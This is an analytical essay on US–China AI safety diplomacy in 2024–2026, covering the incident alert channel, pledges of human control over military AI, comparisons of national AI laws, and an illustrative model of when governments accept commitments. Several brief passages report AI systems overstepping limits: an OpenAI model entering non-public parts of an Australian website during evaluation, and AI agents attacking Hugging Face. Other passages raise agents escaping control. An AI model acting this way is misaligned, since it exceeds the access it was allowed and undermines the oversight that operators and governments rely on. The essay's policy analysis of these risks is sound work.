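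The statement doesn't prevent either country from using AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a president who has five minutes to judge a machine's warning may have little real control. Neither country can check whether the other is complying. Agreeing also required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Still, Biden and Xi agreed on a specific limit to one use of AI, which none of the summit declarations contained.

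### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They did not hold a second round of talks.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date, while the United States issued no similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Trump did tell reporters that he and Xi had talked about working together on AI safety standards. His trade representative said there had been no discussion of chip export controls.

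By September, leaders of American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and the US and Chinese governments had both rejected the idea. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still offered to discuss shared risks with China, including those from models that anyone can download, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Axios story.

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Bessent said he wanted the two countries to agree on how to handle major dangers such as AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

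The two leaders approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

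On 10 November, discussing the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually lead to shared testing, a more demanding commitment than a channel, but a government can describe its testing methods without letting anyone else see its models.

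Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions.

### Do the two governments describe the same agreements?

The September statements are nearly identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The accounts of the Beijing and Shenzhen meetings differ much more.

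| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said they had discussed shared safety standards | Announced an AI dialogue, with no date |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

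The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. Although the disagreement is small, it shows how readily one government can announce that the other has accepted something.

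The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report, includes Xi's remark about human control but no agreement on military AI. Xi also asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, but he had made much the same general point in Shanghai in July, so his request doesn't confirm what Bessent described.

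Bessent was also inconsistent about what the leaders had agreed. In the interview, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

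These would be very different rules. Suppose an officer orders an attack and sends out a hundred drones that choose their own targets. The last version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first might forbid it because the drones are making military decisions by themselves. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he thought he was accepting a rule at all. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers less, but it is better evidence of agreement because both governments published it.

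### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI there. But neither the official Chinese report nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session or any result from one. Bessent may have counted the leaders' conversation as the next round.

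The start date of the dialogue is also unclear. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries had already held their "first dialogue" on AI in New York in September, as part of their trade talks. Either the ministry ignored the 2024 Geneva meeting, or it meant only the first dialogue within the trade talks.

The incident channel also lacks published rules. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

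Suppose an American company's AI agents break into the computers of a Chinese port. The US government might have to warn China within an hour or a week, or not at all if the damage is small. It might not know about the break-in unless the company reports it, which the published statements don't require. If American spies were using the agents, the government would have a strong reason to stay silent. The 1986 nuclear accident convention, despite its gaps, did list the facilities it covered and the information a government had to provide.

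### Why did the American position change?

American policy on AI safety reversed twice in three years. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, refused the Paris statement in early 2025, and agreed to an incident channel with its main rival in 2026. Public concern hardly changed. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Neither American culture nor public opinion can explain the reversals.

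The change of president is the obvious explanation for the first reversal, since Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety. But it can't explain the second, because Trump was president both when Vance refused to sign in Paris and when Bessent proposed the channel in New York.

A change of government also does little to explain why Britain didn't sign in Paris. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That should have made Britain more willing to sign the Paris text, if the text had been strong. China had the same leader throughout and still signed some texts and refused others.

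A country's technological position helps explain what it wants, since limits set the leader back more than the follower. This fits Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and the Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi's call in October for "globally applicable rules and standards", which Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. But the United States was also ahead in 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its lead may have made American leaders unwilling to accept demanding commitments, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds about commitments that required little of them.

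New AI capabilities fit the timing of the second reversal better. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee wrote that Mythos was at least partly responsible for the momentum behind AI safety talks before the May summit. Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to deny China access, then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Paul Triolo, another specialist, wrote that the model had increased concern in both Washington and Beijing.

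This is informed opinion, and neither government has published records that would confirm it. But Bessent's later remarks are consistent with it. In September he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools. He also said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. So an American official who opposed a general slowdown was proposing an alert system after an incident of the kind it was meant to handle.

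This partly supports the causal chain from disaster to commitment, since frightening events seem to have been followed by an agreement. But nobody needed a national memory of Chernobyl, SARS or Bhopal to be alarmed by Mythos. Two countries with very different histories and political systems became interested in the same kind of agreement within a few months, which suggests that the new danger mattered more than their cultures.

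Trade bargaining also influenced the timing. Bessent and He led both the AI talks and the trade talks. Their agenda in New York also included rare earths, the metals whose export China had restricted, and in Washington the two presidents extended their trade truce by two months. An incident channel gave both presidents something to announce while giving up little. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the two exchanging warm words and a brief hug while their disputes over AI chips continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

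The influence of trade is hard to separate from that of new capabilities because both changed before September 2026. The truce may provide a test, since it runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the two governments keep working on the channel, they probably want the channel for its own sake. If they abandon both together, the channel was probably more of a by-product of the trade talks.

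Mythos and the Hugging Face attack probably gave the two governments a reason to talk, and the trade talks gave them an opportunity. Rivalry better explains how little they agreed. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks so can warn its rival about an accident, but is unlikely to let that rival inspect its laboratories.

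### Does culture explain domestic laws better?

Risk culture might have more influence on domestic laws than on international agreements. A government can regulate companies at home without trusting a rival country, and its own voters, courts and agencies have more say in the result.

The EU has the strictest general law, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

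South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, but the fines are small and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI. The government can investigate problems and give advice, and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties.

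The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, though some states have. On 29 September 2026, days after Xi's visit, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

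The table compares these rules with Pew's 2025 figures for concern about AI and Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance.

| | General national or EU-wide rules | Largest fine | More concerned than excited about AI | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Germany 29%, France 35%, Italy 50% | Germany 65, France 86, Italy 75 |
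| South Korea | Binding law | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 16% | 85 |
| Japan | Law without penalties | None | 28% | 92 |
| United States | Voluntary accord | None | 50% | 46 |

Public concern predicts these rules poorly. Americans are much more worried than South Koreans, yet South Korea has a binding national law and the United States has a voluntary accord. Uncertainty avoidance predicts the rules a little better, because the United States has the lowest score and no general law. But Japan has the highest score and a law without penalties, and a single exception matters a lot with only four cases.

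The history of the EU's law also suggests that economic interests can outweigh fear. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct for companies instead. Earlier that month, all three had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. France and Germany had made opposite choices about nuclear power, but each now had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final law included binding rules despite the three countries' opposition.

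The EU later loosened the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, after companies complained about costs and officials fell behind in writing the technical standards. The EU then postponed most of the requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. European politicians had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China, a concern about competitiveness that also helped relax the rules on gene-edited crops. Although the reform loosened rules on hypothetical harms, it also responded to a recent scandal by banning AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

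Even after these changes, the EU's AI law is far stricter than Japan's. Jasanoff's emphasis on institutions explains this better than public fear does. The Commission was used to regulating products by requiring checks before sale, and it applied the same method to high-risk AI when it proposed the law in April 2021, before most Europeans had used a chatbot. Japanese officials often prefer guiding companies to punishing them, and their AI law takes the same approach.

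Her account fits the details less well. It implies that American rules should rely on numbers and European ones on expert judgement. But the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and South Korea set a threshold of 10²⁶ for its safety requirements. Biden's 2023 order had used 10²⁶ before either, so officials on three continents adopted the same kind of rule within about three years. Meanwhile, the White House accord relies on safety teams and auditors, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

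## Which safety commitments can countries with different fears accept?

Governments with different fears can sign the same commitment for different reasons. In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that each country thought the policy sensible for itself, neither made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Even that took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

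The two governments also seem to have had different reasons for talking about AI in 2026. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories than about an American company rushing out a model it can't control. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, wants talks because they give Americans a view of China's progress and weaknesses. A government with that motive could sign a safety commitment even if it didn't fear AI.

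Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes such actors as a shared threat both governments could agree on, because focusing on them left aside what the two governments might do to each other.

### How much fear does a commitment need?

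A simple model shows how fear and mistrust combine. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a government accepts a commitment if

(1 − *q*) · *r* · *p* · *L* > *c* + *q* · *d*

Here *p* is the government's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and *r* is the share of the risk that the commitment removes. *c* is the cost of complying, *q* is the chance that the other side cheats, and *d* is the extra harm from being cheated. The left side is the expected benefit, which a government gets only if the other side keeps its word. The right side is the expected cost.

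In this example, *L* is 100. Binding limits on AI development remove half the risk but require countries to give up a lot, while an incident channel removes a tenth and requires them to give up little.

| Commitment | *r* | *c* | *d* | *p* must exceed, if *q* is 50% | *p* must exceed, if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 12% | 4.9% |
| Incident channel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.3% |

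For binding limits with *q* at 50%, the benefit is 0.5 × 0.5 × *p* × 100, or 25*p*. The cost is 2 + 0.5 × 2, or 3. The government accepts the limits if the benefit is larger than the cost, which requires *p* to be above 12%.

Suppose a worried state puts *p* at 10% and a calm one puts it at 3%. If each puts *q*, the chance that the other will cheat, at 50%, both reject the limits. Only the worried state accepts the channel, so they agree on nothing. If *q* falls to 10%, both accept the channel and the worried state also accepts the limits, though neither is more afraid than before.

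Reducing a state's mistrust can therefore have the same effect as increasing its fear. The worried state would accept limits if its *p* rose from 10% to just above 12% with *q* unchanged, or if *q* fell from 50% to just below 43% with *p* unchanged. But trust can't replace fear completely, because even if the calm state were certain that its rival would comply, it would need a *p* above 4% to accept the limits.

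Extreme mistrust has the opposite effect. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If he meant that China was certain to cheat, then *q* is 100% and the benefit is zero, so no amount of fear would make limits worthwhile.

A worried state can also offer a calm one concessions in return for signing. With *q* at 50%, the channel is worth 0.25 to the worried state and −0.10 to the calm one. A trade concession that moved 0.15 from the worried state to the calm one would leave both better off. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh see this as a danger for the United States, because China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. In their view, the best safeguard is for both governments to see roughly equal risk, so that neither can hold out for concessions.

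The model leaves out a lot, including benefits unrelated to AI safety, such as intelligence about a rival or a success to announce at a summit. If the channel brought a side benefit of 0.3, even a government that saw no danger in AI would agree to it. The model also omits the benefit of precautions that work without a rival's cooperation, such as a country testing its own systems to make accidents less likely. And it represents each government as one person with one estimate, although companies, armies and voters may disagree.

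Finally, it treats *q* as fixed, but inspections could lower it. If inspectors cut *q* from 50% to 10%, the worried state would accept the limits even with as much as 2.3 added to their cost, more than the limits themselves cost. The calm state would refuse the inspectors because it doesn't want the limits.

### What counts as an AI incident?

The incident channel is the easiest of these commitments to accept on cost, but both governments have to know when to use it. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two governments have no shared criteria for giving notice or shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

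In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Whether this was an "incident" depends on the definition:

- The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, requires that harm occurred, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). The Australian case probably doesn't qualify.
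- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The case might qualify.
- Karson and Koh want the US–China channel to cover sudden events that endanger life or property and need "an urgent large-scale response". The case almost certainly doesn't qualify.

Governments with different fears will probably prefer different definitions of an "AI incident." A worried government wants to hear about near misses because they show what could go wrong next time, while a calm one may think reporting them would be embarrassing and pointless. If an agreement doesn't define the term, both can sign it and discover their disagreement only when one of them doesn't report a near miss.

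The term "loss of control" is no clearer. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, where the phrase generally means any situation that falls short of control. Since Chinese officials also treat forbidden political content as a safety problem, a chatbot that evades censorship could in principle count as a loss of control.

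Numerical thresholds would remove some of the ambiguity, but someone has to choose them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, a California law. One threshold in SB 53 is more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. A hack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below it. Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has happened, which is too late for a warning.

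Gomez and colleagues also designed their own criteria and tried them on ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed an international response and two warranted an alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and a case of military targeting, because existing rules exclude military AI. An American–Chinese channel that also excluded military AI would miss some of the events most likely to start a war.

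One useful proposal for countries with different fears is a short list of events to report before any harm occurs, like the diseases that governments must always report to the WHO. The list covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model. Two governments could accept such a list without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but they would still have to define what counts as losing control.

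One of the ten cases was a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude against infrastructure in several countries. It clearly needed a response under these criteria, but Karson and Koh would exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state from the channel. That makes sense because China is unlikely to report its own spies. But in the first hours of an attack, when a warning would help most, investigators often can't tell who is behind it.

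### Who would send the alert, and who would answer?

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the proposed channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres exchange messages about the governments' own weapons, but private companies run the most advanced AI models. Some recent break-ins by AI became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies, and warns that it could hide failures that developers should answer for.

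Without a duty to report, a government could still pass on what companies tell it, so the channel would not be pointless. But China would hear mainly about the incidents that American companies chose to disclose. Karson and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but would start building the channel anyway because those systems could take too long to mature.

China may also not answer a hotline call in a crisis. After American aircraft accidentally bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Freeman and McFarland (2026) argue in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Chinese leaders distrust hotlines because they think such safety devices encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Chinese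 officials also can't respond until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days.

The defence telephone link between the US and China has worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020, an American general used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that Trump wasn't about to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed the call because it believed an American attack might be imminent. If they are right, China answers when it is afraid, and it would answer an AI alert only if its leaders already saw the danger.

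A better-designed channel could help. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposed text link that would let a junior official acknowledge a message without replying to it. Karson and Koh would give the channel to civilian agencies and keep it in regular use. The existing defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too long if AI agents are spreading through a power grid.

### Comparing tests without comparing secrets

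Countries may find it easier to share methods for testing AI than to share alerts, because sharing a method doesn't require admitting a mistake. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both governments to exchange ways of testing models and reducing their risks, without bargaining over what each side does in return. Mistrust matters less here because a country that learns a better test can use it at home even if the other side ignores the advice it receives.

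The experts may already have similar results to discuss. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's. But sharing a detailed test for bioweapons knowledge may help someone who wants a weapon, and sharing results reveals what a country's models can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

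Two laboratories can run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the result is too dangerous to release the model. Settling that question requires officials with authority as well as technical experts. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the 2024 talks in Geneva went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

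The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It also suggests that the United States consider publishing some safety practices even if China doesn't reciprocate, because Americans also benefit if Chinese models are safer. This works only if researchers can separate safety from capability, but some methods that make a model more obedient also make it more useful.

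### How much human control?

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals for military AI that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published in September 2026. Sisson and Jiang had both taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

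Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the term to justify different amounts of AI autonomy.

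Countries give up far more by requiring human control in cyber defence than over nuclear launches, because waiting for a person could mean losing the network. But Jiang warns that a defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might see the response as an attack and retaliate. Countries would therefore give up the most in some of the situations where the rule would be most useful. Bessent has given several versions of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, ranging from human control that would require little sacrifice to control that would require a lot.

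Sisson's narrow list of forbidden targets seems more promising than a general promise about "military decisions", because each government can work out what it is giving up. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

### What would trigger limits, and who would judge a breach?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much too soon.

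The Center for American Progress proposed that the U.S. and Chinese governments define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development. It took the phrase from a post by Chinese state television, which had called for separating such threats from mere "technological competition". The broadcaster probably wants the distinction to stop Washington from presenting chip controls as safety measures. A joint statement using the phrase could satisfy both organizations, but they would disagree over the first decision about a real model. The broadcaster also demanded that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

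Judging whether a country has broken a commitment would be even harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council then decides whether the country broke the rules, and can require extra monitoring or make the country give up AI hardware. The deadlines are short so that other countries will wait for a ruling instead of acting alone.

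A government that needs several days to agree on any reply could miss the first deadline without having cheated, and a frightened rival might take the silence as proof of guilt. Different fears matter even after both governments have signed, because the more worried one will want to act on weaker evidence.

Limits look out of reach for now in any case. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported their opposing positions.

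### Do modest agreements help or get in the way?

Some critics think small agreements take the place of serious ones. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Center for American Progress criticizes another American idea, which is to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" against cyberattacks. It considers this insufficient after the summer's incidents.

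Others doubt that a channel would change the rivalry. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, says that a channel is easily achievable but that companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. Worse, Freeman and McFarland's history suggests that China may get the diplomatic benefit of an agreement without intending to use the channel. China has often negotiated hotlines to repair relations after one crisis and then ignored them in the next.

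Supporters reply that a modest agreement doesn't need much trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that the two countries recognise they are both vulnerable. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust for the survival of its dialogue with Tsinghua. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings to agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea.

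A channel can displace a stronger agreement only if one is available, and Trump isn't offering one. The objection would be more convincing after a change of president or a serious accident, when leaders might cite the channel as proof that they had already acted.

Whether small agreements build trust depends on how governments use them. In the model, the worried state accepts binding limits once *q* falls from 50% to just below 43%, and a few honest, prompt alerts might lower it that far. But a channel that nobody answers could be worse than no channel, because if one unanswered alert raised *q* to 60%, the required *p* would rise from 12% to 16% for the limits and from 5% to 6.5% for the channel itself.

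The calm state would need evidence about AI itself before accepting limits, because it doesn't think the danger is great enough. Even a reliable channel wouldn't persuade it otherwise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress therefore wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.
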